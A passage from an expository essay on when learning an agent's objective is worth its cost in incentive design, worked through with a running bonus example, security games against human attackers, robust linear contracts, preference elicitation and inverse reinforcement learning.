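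That is very little for an answer that halves the range of possible values. The answer can change only the order of the offers, which matters only if the neighbour would have accepted either one, and the probability of that is 0.25. In that case, switching the order after a no gains 0.7 − 5/8 = 0.075. Alice says no half the time, so the value is 0.25 × 0.075 × 0.5. With acceptance probabilities α_x and α_y, Baarslag and Kaisers's general formula is (u_x/2 − 5/16) × α_x × α_y, for u_x between 5/8 and 3/4. If u_x is below 5/8, the system offers y first even after a no, so the question is worth zero.

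A question with less evenly likely answers would be better. If u_x is 0.7, the system could ask whether deal y is worth more than 0.7. Alice would say no 40% of the time, so her answer would remove slightly less uncertainty, but its value would be 0.01. Learning the exact value of deal y would be no more useful, because the system only needs to know which deal is better. If u_x is 0.6, asking whether deal y is worth more than 3/4 has no value. Asking whether it is worth more than 0.6 has a small positive value, even though Alice would say yes four times out of five.

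A designer should judge a question by the decisions its answer might change. A popular shortcut is to ask whichever question most reduces uncertainty, usually measured by entropy. Baarslag and Kaisers object that only a few agreements are likely to come out of a negotiation, so most facts about the user's preferences don't matter. Vendrov and colleagues make the same point about recommendations.

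The other shortcut is to keep asking until confidence reaches some threshold, such as 85%. Dong and colleagues point out that this ignores the stakes. In one of their test problems, a program gets 1 point for guessing an animal correctly, and in another it gets 10 for diagnosing an illness correctly. A question that raises the chance of being right from 80% to 90% adds 0.1 points to the expected score for the animal and 1 point for the illness. If each question deducts 0.5 points, the program should ask about the illness and guess the animal, but with an 85% threshold it would ask in both cases.

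These shortcuts do have the advantage of needing less information. A designer can measure its own uncertainty without knowing how it will use what it learns. If it expects to use the same knowledge for many decisions it can't yet foresee, that may be a good enough reason to reduce uncertainty in general.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. The former employer in the running example is a simple case. An answer that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, and by the formula 4 × (a − p), with p = 0.6, raising its accuracy to as much as 60% adds nothing. Each percentage point beyond 60% adds 0.04, up to the full 1.6.

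For most goods, each additional unit is worth less to the buyer than the last, but here the first ten percentage points are useless and the next forty have value. As Chade and Schlee (2001) describe in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, this means that nobody buys small quantities of information, and a small change in price can have a large effect on how much people buy.

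Suppose the designer can buy more accuracy at 0.033 for each percentage point above 50%. Each point above 60% is worth 0.04, but the first ten points are worth nothing. All fifty points would cost 1.65 and be worth 1.6, so the designer buys none. If the price falls to 0.031, all fifty cost 1.55, and the designer buys them all.

*Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, by Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which students behaved roughly as the theory predicts. The students guessed whether a jar was red or blue. A red jar held 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, and a blue jar held the reverse. They saw four random balls for free and could pay to see up to five more. A correct guess earned 1,000 units of experimental money and a wrong one earned 300, and whatever they had spent on balls was deducted in either case.

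A student who has seen three red balls and one blue should guess red. One more blue ball wouldn't change that, and two more would only make the counts equal, so buying one or two balls is pointless. Three more balls are worth about 16 units in total, and five are worth about 30. To maximise average earnings, the student should therefore buy all five if they cost less than about 6 units each, and otherwise none. The price could be anything up to 100, so in most cases the right choice was to buy nothing.

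In another version of the experiment, the students decided how many balls to buy after seeing only two, knowing they would later see two more for free. Two red balls support a guess of red as strongly as three red and one blue. But now even one extra ball was worth something, because together with the two free ones it could change the guess. The students bought more balls in this case. When the balls they had already seen were evenly split, the promise of free ones made them buy fewer.

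A question can be worthless alone but valuable in combination with others, so a designer that values its questions one at a time may stop asking too early. The alternative is to plan a whole sequence of questions, but according to Baarslag and Kaisers, this usually requires too much computation.

The Radner-Stiglitz result holds only under certain conditions, and Chade and Schlee stress two of them. The first is that the designer's best decision must change smoothly as information increases from zero, which fails if the designer starts out indifferent between two decisions. If the probability of a low cost is exactly 0.5, bonuses of 2 and 6 are equally good, and even an answer that is right 51% of the time is worth 0.04. The second is that a little information must not have a chance of revealing a lot. Suppose the former employer has a 10% chance of knowing the agent's cost exactly, and otherwise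 admits to not knowing it. Asking them is worth a tenth of the value of perfect information, or 0.16, while an answer that is always available but right only 60% of the time is worth nothing.

Many designs also have more than two settings, so slight information may lead to a slight adjustment. De Lara and Gossner use the example of a person deciding whether to insure something valuable, and for how much. The person is about to learn that the probability of a loss is either slightly higher or slightly lower than they thought. If neither result would lead them to buy insurance, the news is worth nothing. If they can't decide whether to buy, its value is proportional to the size of the shift. If they already plan to buy, they will adjust the amount of cover, and the value grows with the square of the shift, so it is positive but tiny when the shift is small. A designer that can fine-tune a payment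 is often in this last position.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the result depends on what counts as a small amount of information. He measures the amount by how far the answers move the decision-maker's beliefs on average. If the decision-maker gets the most useful information of each size, even the first bit has a positive marginal value, and the returns never increase. If the decision-maker gets the least useful, the first bit is almost always worthless.

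This is consistent with Chade and Schlee's proof that changing the units in which information is measured cannot remove the problem if the first units cost something. New units leave the designer with the same list of questions, while Whitmeyer lets it choose from all possible ones. A designer with a small budget can therefore look for decisive answers about a few agents. If it faces ten agents whose costs are unrelated, finding out one agent's cost exactly is worth 1.6, while getting an answer that is right 60% of the time about each of the ten is worth nothing.

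### When the prior is itself a guess

All these calculations start from a prior, and a designer that doesn't know what an agent wants may not have a good one. It would then be relying on a guess to decide whether to learn more. Vendrov and colleagues take the prior from a system's earlier interactions with other users, and Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate the probabilities. Either method may be badly wrong about a particular person.

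But the designer only needs to know whether a different prior would change its decision, which it can check by repeating the calculation with other priors. Suppose the former employer is right 80% of the time and charges 0.5 for an answer.

| Probability that the cost is low | Value of perfect information | Value of asking the former employer | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | No |
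| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 | No |

Asking is worthwhile if the probability is between 0.325 and 0.675, so a designer that is sure only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.65 can ask. The table also shows that perfect information is never worth more than 2, whatever the prior, so the designer can turn down any information that costs more than that, even without settling on a probability.

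If the plausible priors lie on both sides of the boundary, a mistake may still do little harm. A designer that asks when the true probability is 0.7 gives up 0.5 for an answer worth 0.4, a net loss of 0.1.

Mistakes further from the boundary reduce the payoff more, because a designer with the wrong prior will also misuse the answer. Suppose it believes that 60% of agents have a low cost, when 95% do. Without asking, it would offer 2 and get 7.6 on average. If it asks, it will raise its offer to 6 whenever it hears "high", although 83% of those agents would have accepted 2. Its average payoff falls to 7 even before it pays for the answer, so it would do better to ignore what it hears.

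The accuracy of the answer is usually a guess too, so the designer should also try several values for it. With a prior of 0.6, an answer that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.4, less than the former employer charges.

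## Designing without learning the objective

If the former employer charges too much, or there is nobody to ask, the designer has to choose an incentive using what it already knows. It can pick the incentive with the best average payoff, the best worst-case payoff or the smallest worst-case regret. In the running example, each rule leads to a different choice.

The Bayesian Stackelberg approach goes by the average under the prior, so the designer offers 2.

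Maximin ignores probabilities. The designer works out the lowest payoff each design could bring and picks the design for which this is highest:

Maximin value = max over d of [ min over θ of u(d, θ) ]

A bonus of 2 could bring nothing, whereas a bonus of 6 always brings 4, so a maximin designer offers 6.

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, but it works with regrets instead of payoffs:

Maximum regret of d = max over θ of [ max over d′ of u(d′, θ) − u(d, θ) ]

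Minimax regret = min over d of the maximum regret of d

Both fixed bonuses have a maximum regret of 4, but the designer can do better by tossing a coin to choose between them. It then overpays by 4 half the time if the cost is 2 and misses out on 4 half the time if the cost is 6, so its average regret is 2 in either case. Changing the odds would raise the average regret in one of the two cases.

| Design | Payoff if the cost is 2 | Payoff if the cost is 6 | Average under the prior | Maximum regret |
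|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 2 | 8 | 0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Offer 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin | 6 | 2 | 4.4 | 2 |

The coin only helps if the designer judges its plan before the coin lands. Afterwards, the designer has offered either 2 or 6, and its regret may again be 4. A designer with many agents can avoid this problem by offering 2 to a random half of them and 6 to the rest. Its average regret will then be close to 2 per agent, whatever the mix of costs.

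### Why maximin guards the wrong target

Suppose the agent's cost might also be 9. A maximin designer would offer 9 and keep only 1, because any smaller bonus might bring nothing. It would do this even if only one agent in a thousand had such a high cost. A designer that minimises its maximum regret would still choose between 2 and 6 by tossing a coin. It would have little regret if an agent with a cost of 9 refused, because it could have earned at most 1 from that agent.

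Nguyen and colleagues make the same point with a security game that has three targets and one guard:

| Target | Defender's payoff if the attacker meets the guard | Defender's payoff if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

The defender knows very little about the attacker. At each target, the attacker gains between 0 and 10 if the guard is absent and loses between 0 and 4 if the guard is there.

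Maximin keeps the guard at target 1 all the time. An attack there is the worst thing that can happen, and the attacker may want nothing else. This guarantees the defender −6, and it could not guarantee as much if the guard ever left. But the guard's presence at target 1 only improves the defender's payoff by 1. If the attacker is interested only in target 2, he finds it unprotected and the defender gets −6. A defender that had known this would have put the guard at target 2 and got 5, so its regret is 11. (In this worst case the attacker loses nothing if he meets the guard at target 2 and gains nothing elsewhere, so he is still willing to attack it.)

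To minimise maximum regret, Nguyen and colleagues have the guard spend 34% of its time at target 1, 44% at target 2 and 22% at target 3, and they report a maximum regret of 6.2. An attacker who wants only target 2 finds it unprotected 56% of the time, and each attack then leaves the defender 11 worse off than if the guard had been there, so the defender's regret is 11 × 0.56, or about 6.2. For an attacker who wants only target 3, the loss is 8 and the target is unprotected 78% of the time, so the regret is also about 6.2. Moving some of the guard's time from one of these two targets to the other would lower one regret and raise the other.

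The guard spends a third of its time at target 1, even though it saves so little there, because its presence can send the attacker elsewhere. This also means that the maximum regret is higher than 6.2. Suppose the attacker has nothing to gain or lose at targets 2 and 3, and target 1 is only just worth attacking when the guard is there 34% of the time. He attacks target 1, and the defender gets −6.66. With slightly more protection at target 1, he would have gone to target 2, where the guard could have spent nearly all of the remaining 66%. The defender would then have got about 1.26, so its regret is about 7.9. Nguyen and colleagues used an approximate method to search for the worst case, which may be why they missed this one. The best split is closer to 44%, 39% and 17%, with a maximum regret of about 6.7, which is still far below 11.

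### Ruling out some attacks

Maximin is so extreme in this example partly because the attacker's payoffs could be almost anything. If the defender can narrow them down, it can rule out some attacks. In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013) first calculate the least and the most the attacker could expect from each target. He can get at least the largest of the minimums, so he will never attack a target whose maximum is lower than that. The defender then maximises its worst payoff over the remaining targets.

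Suppose a defender knows only that an attacker gains between 8 and 10 from hitting target A unprotected, between 1 and 3 from hitting target B unprotected, and nothing if he meets the guard. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target. If the guard spends 72% of its time at A and the rest at B, the attacker can expect at least 8 × 0.28 = 2.24 from A and at most 3 × 0.72 = 2.16 from B. He will attack A, and the defender will lose 0.28 on average. If the defender had no idea which target the attacker preferred, it could do no better than split the guard's time evenly and lose 0.5 on average.

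Kiekintveld and colleagues argue that experts find it easier to give a range than a probability distribution. Ranges also make the calculation faster. Bayesian Stackelberg games are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large one quickly, but the time their range-based method takes grows roughly with the square of the number of targets.

### When learning cannot pay

The coin toss has a maximum regret of 2. Perfect information is also worth at most 2 in the running example, when the two costs are equally likely.

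The two numbers are equal for a general reason. For any prior:

1. The value of perfect information equals the average regret of the best guess.
2. The best guess has the lowest average regret of all designs, so its average regret is no higher than that of the design that minimises maximum regret.
3. A design's average regret cannot exceed its maximum regret.

The value of perfect information is therefore at most the minimax regret, whatever the prior. If the designer can randomise and there are finitely many designs and objectives, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the two are equal for at least one prior, which statisticians call least favourable.

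This gives the designer a test that requires no prior. If minimax regret is below the cost of learning, learning is not worthwhile. The maximum regret of any design is an upper limit on the value of learning, so the designer doesn't have to find the design that minimizes it. For example, a fixed bonus of 6 is enough to rule out information that costs more than 4.

The test can rule learning out, but it cannot show that learning is worthwhile. If information costs 1.8, it costs less than the minimax regret of 2, but when there is a 60% chance that the agent's cost is low, even perfect information is worth only 1.6.

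If the designer must set one bonus for n tasks, its minimax regret is 2 × n. Information that costs 3 therefore cannot be worth buying for one task, where the regret is 2, but it might be for two tasks, where the regret is 4.

The test also works for continuous ranges. If the agent's cost can be anything from 2 to 6, minimax regret rises to 4 × ln 2, or about 2.8. The designer achieves this by drawing its bonus b at random, with density 1/(10 − b) between 2 and 6, and offering exactly 6 in the remaining 31% of cases.

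Underestimating minimax regret can make the test reject information that is worth buying. A security planner that relied on 6.2 would refuse to pay 6.5 to learn the attacker's payoffs, even though the true limit is about 6.7 and 6.5 might be a good price. If minimax regret is too high to accept, the designer can also use it to choose which questions to ask and when to stop, as later sections describe.

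### Contracts that need little knowledge of the agent

Economists have looked for contracts that protect an employer who doesn't know everything an agent can do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) assumes the employer knows some of the agent's possible actions and their costs to the agent, but the agent may have other actions unknown to the employer. The employer sees only the output, cannot pay less than zero, and judges a contract by the lowest average profit it could bring.

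A linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output, guarantees the employer a minimum average profit. Suppose the share is one third, and the employer knows of an action that would leave the agent with 400 on average after its costs. The agent will choose a different action only if that leaves it with at least 400 on average, so its pay must average at least 400. The employer keeps two units of output for every one it pays the agent, so it keeps at least 800 on average.

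Other contracts may guarantee less. Suppose the known action produces 900 and costs the agent 100. With a one-third share, the agent earns 200 after costs, so the employer is sure of at least 400. If the employer instead paid a flat bonus of 300 whenever output reached 600, the agent would still earn 200 from the known action. But the agent might also have a costless action that produces 600 slightly more than two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. It would prefer that action, and the employer would make only about 200.

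Carroll proved that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. The employer knows only a lower limit on what the agent will earn, so it needs a relation between the agent's pay and its own profit to work out a lower limit on profit. Carroll shows that, for any contract, a straight line gives this relation. If pay is plotted against output, the line never falls below the contract, and the contract's guarantee depends only on the line. With the line itself as the contract, the agent earns at least as much and the guarantee is at least as good.

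If the known action produces y on average and costs c, the best share is √(c/y) and the guarantee is (√y − √c)². With an output of 900 and a cost of 100, the share is one third and the guarantee is 400.

The designer still needs to know something about the agent's costs, but an upper limit is enough, because an agent with lower costs earns more from the same action. In the running example the cost is at most 6, so the best share is about 77%, or a bonus of 7.75. This guarantees the designer only 0.5, while a bonus of 6 guarantees 4 if the agent can only do the task or refuse. The larger bonus protects the designer when the agent might have other options, such as a careless attempt that costs nothing and succeeds about a quarter of the time. A bonus of 6 guarantees nothing against options of this kind, because an agent with a cost of 6 gains nothing by doing the task properly and would prefer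 any free attempt with some chance of success.

Carroll also considers whether the employer could learn more by offering a menu of contracts and letting the agent's choice reveal what it can do. A menu does not improve the employer's guarantee. But if the known action costs the agent anything, an employer that learned all the agent's options before writing the contract could guarantee itself more.

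Randomising helps here, as it does in the running example. Kambhampati (2022) proved in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that choosing at random among linear contracts has a better guarantee than the best single linear contract, unless that contract gives the agent no share. As with the coin toss, the employer has to judge its plan before the draw.

### Hedging against human attackers

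Researchers have tested whether a defender does better by hedging or by learning how people attack. The defender knew the attackers' rewards and penalties, but not how people would weigh them. The basic game had three guards and eight targets, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Participants saw the reward and penalty for attacking each target and the probability of meeting a guard there, then chose one to attack. They earned more money if they chose well.

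The hedging method, MATCH, assumes that the attacker will probably choose his best target, but limits the damage if he doesn't. For each point of expected payoff he gives up by choosing another target, the defender's payoff may fall by at most β points. The defender gets the same guarantee as with maximin when β is zero, and plays the ordinary Stackelberg strategy when β is very large. The researchers initially set β to 1 and did not tune it.

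*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) compared MATCH with a strategy that assumed noisily rational attackers and used an estimate of how noisy they were. In the experiment, 363 people recruited online played 8,823 games. On 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better on 42 and the learned model on 6, with no significant difference on the other 52. The model's predictions did not fit the players' choices in 83 of the 100 sets. When the researchers estimated the noise separately for each of 15 sets on which MATCH had won, MATCH still won on 8 and drew on 7.

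A year later, a learned model did better. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* and called it SUQR, short for subjective utility quantal response. It assumes that people add up the pros and cons of a target instead of calculating expected payoffs. The probability of an attack on a target is proportional to exp(w₁x + w₂R + w₃P), where x is the probability of meeting a guard, R is the reward and P is the penalty, written as a negative number.

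From 33 people playing ten games, the researchers estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Ten percentage points of extra protection therefore deterred people about as much as a reward 2.7 points lower. They then compared SUQR with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs in each of four experiments:

| Attackers and game | SUQR significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
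|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. SUQR had a smaller advantage against them. Its advantage was also smaller in the larger game until the researchers estimated new weights from 388 attacks. Knowledge about one group in one game was therefore still useful elsewhere, but less so.

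These scores probably exaggerate the usual difference between the methods, because the researchers picked payoffs for which the methods recommended clearly different strategies. They also didn't subtract the cost of collecting the data. And a defender can still hedge while using what it has learned. When the researchers gave MATCH the SUQR weights and used the model to choose β, SUQR's lead in the first experiment shrank from 13–1 to 5–3.

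A defender that faces the same attackers repeatedly also needs a strategy for the period before it has learned much. Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), asked people to play poachers who set snares in a park with 25 areas and nine rangers. Each experiment had five rounds spread over about two weeks, and an average of 38 people played all five. The defender had no data in the first round, so it used maximin. It then either kept using maximin or switched to a model that it updated after every round.

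All three existing models did significantly worse than maximin in the second round. With most of the animals near the edges of the park, a version of SUQR scored −5.26 and maximin scored −0.18. With most of them near the centre, the same model needed all five rounds to make up for its early losses. The other two models had not made up for theirs by the end with either layout.

More players would not have solved the problem, because the first round's patrols had shown players only a few levels of protection and the models had no data on how people would respond to the others. Kar and colleagues designed a model called SHARP that changes its predictions only slightly in response to the attackers' early successes and failures. It scored −0.10 in the second round with the animals near the edges, and it outperformed the other models in every round. Without this limit on early changes, it did worse.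 A follow-up study, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), found that SHARP also outperformed other models against wildlife security experts in Indonesia.

A designer that learns while it operates should count such early losses as a drawback of learning this way. In a real park, a round may last for months, and rangers can't bring back the animals that poachers kill during that time.

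### How much caution is too much

The main objection to hedging is that it wastes information. A designer that is rightly 95% sure of a low cost gets 7.6 on average by offering 2, but only 5.8 by tossing a coin. In this case hedging loses 1.8, nine times the 0.2 that perfect information would add to the best guess.

The result also depends heavily on which objectives the designer considers possible. Adding a cost of 9 to the list makes a maximin designer raise its bonus from 6 to 9. Minimax regret is less sensitive to unlikely cases with little at stake, but an unlikely case with a lot at stake can still dominate the decision.

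Maximin in its simplest form allows for an attacker who might do anything, and Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014) acknowledge in *Stop the Compartmentalization* that this can lead to extremely conservative strategies. A designer can respond by ruling out some attacker behavior. The paper also uses a less pessimistic assumption, that an attacker is at least as likely to choose a target with a higher expected payoff as one with a lower payoff. This excludes the most perverse attackers without requiring the defender to estimate how noisy the other attackers' choices are.

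Studying the worst case may also be worthwhile even if it is unlikely. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, want theory to produce fairly simple designs that still work outside the situation they were made for. They argue that studying the situations hardest for the designer helps to find such designs. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, presents robust models as an addition to Bayesian ones rather than a replacement.

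A designer can combine the two approaches. Suppose the designer in the running example trusts its prior but wants an average payoff of at least 1 even if the agent's cost is high. It can offer 6 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. Its average payoff under the prior is then 4.6, only 0.2 less than its best guess would give.

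## Asking the agent and watching what it does

A designer that would lose too much by hedging can try to learn the agent's objective without changing its incentives. It can question the agent or somebody who knows it, or study what the agent already does. The designer can ask directly for the number it needs, though the answer may be wrong. Behaviour is better evidence of what the agent prefers, but it often doesn't show how strong the preference is.

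### How answers narrow the possibilities

A bound query asks whether a quantity is above some value. In the running example, an honest answer to "Is your cost more than 4?" resolves the uncertainty. If the cost could be anything from 2 to 6, the answer would halve the range, and minimax regret would fall from about 2.8 to 1.73 after a "no" or 1.62 after a "yes". The best threshold is slightly lower, at 3.93, where regret would be 1.67 after either answer.

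In a comparison, a person says which of two options they prefer. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes each option by its attributes and assumes that a person values an option at the weighted sum of its attributes. Suppose housing policy A scores 8 for efficiency and 2 for fairness, while policy B scores 4 and 5. An official gives efficiency a weight of w and fairness 1 − w. If the official prefers A, then 8w + 2(1 − w) is at least 4w + 5(1 − w), so w is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. Further answers can rule out more of the possible weights.

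People sometimes give inconsistent answers, especially when they like two options almost equally. Vayanos and colleagues therefore allow the chosen option to be slightly worse than the other, and they cap the total error across all questions. If the official might be wrong by up to 0.7 points, choosing A shows only that w is at least 0.33. This makes the answer less informative, but a small mistake no longer rules out the true value of w.

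A rating measures how strongly someone prefers one option to another. If the official could reliably say that A is better by exactly 1 point, we could work out from that one answer that w is 4/7. But people make more errors when they rate than when they choose, which is one reason surveys often use choices. Surveys also tend to stop after about ten questions to avoid tiring people.

None of these answers about housing policies would reveal how much money the official would accept. To set a payment, a designer has to include money in the options. The bound query about the agent's cost does this, since it amounts to a choice between doing the task for a payment of 4 and not doing it.

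### Choosing the next question

A designer with a prior can calculate the value of each question and ask the best one, while a designer without a prior can choose the questions that most improve its worst-case outcome. Vayanos and colleagues assume the answers will be as unhelpful as possible and look for the questions that still lead to the best final recommendation. They found that the best questions depend on whether the designer wants to maximise its lowest payoff or minimise its maximum regret.

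A motivating example was the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which has to weigh efficiency against fairness when it allocates housing. More than 66,000 people in the city were homeless on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the past year. Officials could say which of two policies they preferred, but found it very hard to spell out everything they valued.

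Security planners usually ask risk analysts to assess an attacker's payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues simulated this in 2014. The defender began with a range for the attacker's reward and a range for his penalty at each target. A query covered one target and asked whether the reward and the penalty there were above the midpoints of their ranges. Each of the four possible answers halved both ranges. The defender then recalculated its minimax regret and picked another target to ask about, in one of four ways:

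| Strategy | How it picks the next target | Computing time relative to random |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Largest reduction in minimax regret, averaged over the four answers | About 20 times |
| Optimistic | Largest reduction if the answer rules out the attacker payoffs behind the current maximum regret | 1.08 times |
| Pessimistic | The same kind of calculation, but expecting an unhelpful answer | 1.24 times |
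| Random | By chance | 1 |

With five targets, the myopic strategy lowered regret most and the random one least, though the differences were small. With 20 targets, the myopic strategy took too long to run, and the optimistic strategy lowered regret significantly faster than the pessimistic and random ones, probably because it focuses on the payoffs that are causing the regret. Random questions reduce uncertainty just as much, but often about targets that don't affect the patrol.

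These simulations treated every answer as correct. A real analyst who puts a reward on the wrong side of the midpoint permanently excludes the true value, because later questions only narrow the wrong half. The myopic strategy also gives the four answers equal weight, which amounts to using a prior.

### Poachers in Uganda

In *Making the most of Our Regrets*, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues applied the same approach to wildlife protection, where the payoffs depend largely on how many animals are in each area. Rangers can find this out by flying a drone instead of asking a question. Because a drone passes over several neighbouring areas, the planner has to choose a path rather than a single target.

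The method scores each area by the difference between what the defender expects there under its current patrol plan and what it expects under the best plan for the worst-case payoffs. It then looks for a path with a high total score. The researchers tested it in simulated parks with 25 areas, using five flights that each covered three areas. They assumed each flight halved the uncertainty about the areas it covered. The chosen paths lowered regret significantly more than random paths and took no longer to calculate.

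Unlike the drone tests, other parts of the study used real data. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park had recorded 40,611 observations during a year of patrols. The researchers divided the park into 2,423 one-kilometre squares and counted 2,352 poaching attacks in 2012. They fitted models of poachers' behaviour to 80% of the attacks and tested them on the rest.

The best model was a version of SUQR that also included how far poachers had to travel. Given one square with an attack and one without, it ranked the attacked square higher 73% of the time, compared with 67% for SUQR without distance and 50% for guessing. A model of perfectly rational poachers predicted attacks extremely badly, so a planner that used one to interpret the attacks would probably misjudge what the poachers wanted.

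The study also compared the rangers' real patrols with patrols designed to minimise maximum regret, using ten random sets of 50 squares. The designed patrols had significantly lower maximum regret. This is weak evidence that they would have saved more animals, because the researchers themselves had added the uncertainty about animal numbers, and the rangers were presumably not trying to minimise maximum regret.

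### When people don't know what they want

Zhang and Parkes reject direct questions for their own purposes but accept that such questions have worked in auctions for bundles of goods and in software interface design. People in those settings can usually work out what they want if asked patiently enough, but someone who has never used a product may not be able to.

In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) consider a company that wants to forecast demand for a new product. Consumers can find out what the product is worth to them only with some effort. A standard way to ask them for this value is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism. Each person names a value, a random draw sets a price, and they buy at that price if it is no higher than the value they named. Their answer affects whether they buy but not the price, so they do best to name their true value,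 or their best estimate of it.

The estimates may all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose half of people will value the product at 1 and half at 0. Everybody sees the same free demonstration, which is equally likely to be flashy or honest. A flashy demonstration impresses everybody, while an honest one impresses only those who will value the product. Nobody can tell which kind they have seen, and trying the product properly costs more than 1, so nobody does.

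Unimpressed people name a value of 0. Impressed people have a two-thirds chance of valuing the product, so they name 2/3. The average answer is therefore 2/3 after a flashy demonstration and about 1/3 after an honest one, although the true average is 1/2 in both cases. A company that knew the prior would have estimated the average more accurately from it than by asking people.

Camara and colleagues add a stage before the BDM questions. Each person first predicts the average value that the others will name and earns a bonus based on the prediction's accuracy. The bonus follows a proper scoring rule, so people expect to earn the most by stating what they believe. They then name their own values as before, and the company averages them.

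The bonus for predicting others' answers can also lead people to learn how much they value the product themselves. Someone who was impressed by the demonstration but finds the product worthless after trying it can infer that the demonstration was flashy, so others will name high values. A large enough bonus makes trying the product worthwhile. People keep learning until knowing their own value would no longer help them predict others' answers. Their remaining errors are nearly unrelated, so they cancel out in the average of a large group.

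In the best equilibrium, the company's estimate approaches the one it would get if everybody knew their own value. In the worst, it is at least as good as the estimate the company would make if it knew the prior and asked nobody. The worst case can arise when nobody learns anything. Everyone may then name the same value, and because that answer is easy to predict, nobody has a reason to start learning.

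The mechanism recovers only the average, which is often not what an incentive designer needs. In the running example, a bonus equal to the average cost does worse than a bonus of either 2 or 6. Camara and colleagues proved that for statistics that depend on how values are spread, such as the number of buyers at a given price, no mechanism, including theirs, can guarantee that asking does at least as well as not asking in every equilibrium.

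Their positive result also requires very large groups, a prior that all participants share, and bonuses that may have to grow without limit. They leave testing the mechanism on real people to others. The mechanism can't help with a single agent, because there are no other participants' answers to predict.

### What behaviour reveals

A designer can watch the agent instead of asking it questions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of a psychologist trying to work out what motivates a mouse.

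The basic result is a condition that Ng and Russell published in 2000. It assumes that the observer knows where each action leads, and sees what the agent does in every state. The observed policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

- R lists the reward for each state.
- P_π is a table of probabilities. Each row gives the agent's chances of moving from one state to each of the others when it follows its policy.
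- P_a is the same kind of table for an agent that takes action a everywhere.
- γ is the discount factor.
- I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1 in matrix arithmetic.
- (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each starting state if the agent keeps to its policy. It equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R and so on: the reward now, plus the discounted reward one step later, plus the reward two steps later.
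- The inequality has to hold in every state.

In words, the agent must never be able to reach a better position, on average, by departing from its policy for one step.

Suppose a worker spends each day either at the office or at home, and chooses each day whether to stay put or switch places for the next day. The worker always switches when at the office and stays put when at home. Let a day at the office be worth r_o to the worker and a day at home r_h. Starting at home is worth r_h/(1 − γ), and starting at the office is worth r_o + γr_h/(1 − γ). The difference is r_h − r_o, so the condition reduces to r_h ≥ r_o.

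All the reward functions below satisfy it. To get the worker to the office, the employer has to pay a daily bonus that makes up the difference.

| Worth of a day at the office | Worth of a day at home | Bonus needed per office day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | Just over 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | Just over 1 |
| 5 | 6 | Just over 1 |
| 0 | 100 | Just over 100 |
| 3 | 3 | Any positive amount |

In the last row, the worker doesn't care where they are. A constant reward function like this fits any behaviour, because an indifferent agent might do anything, including stay at home every day.

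Amin and Singh regard much of this ambiguity as superficial, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the agent's behaviour in any environment. They compare multiplying to counting in cents instead of dollars. But an employer who is about to offer a bonus can safely ignore only the adding, as the table shows.

Amin and Singh take a different kind of ambiguity more seriously. If the worker could also go to a café but always stays at home, an observer can't tell whether they prefer the café to the office. The observer could find out by watching what the worker does when home is not an option.

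Researchers have often dealt with ambiguity by adding a rule for picking one reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggested picking the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. If each reward could be anything from 0 to 100, this rule would pick 0 for the office and 100 for home. The employer would then offer the worker a bonus of 100 to come in, when a bonus of 1 might have been enough.

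### Imitating an agent and influencing it

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a machine imitating an expert can score nearly as well as the expert on the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function.

Recommendations can work in the same way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. The app only has to rank the routes, but a city that wanted to pay drivers to avoid a bridge would also need to know how strongly they preferred the bridge to other routes.

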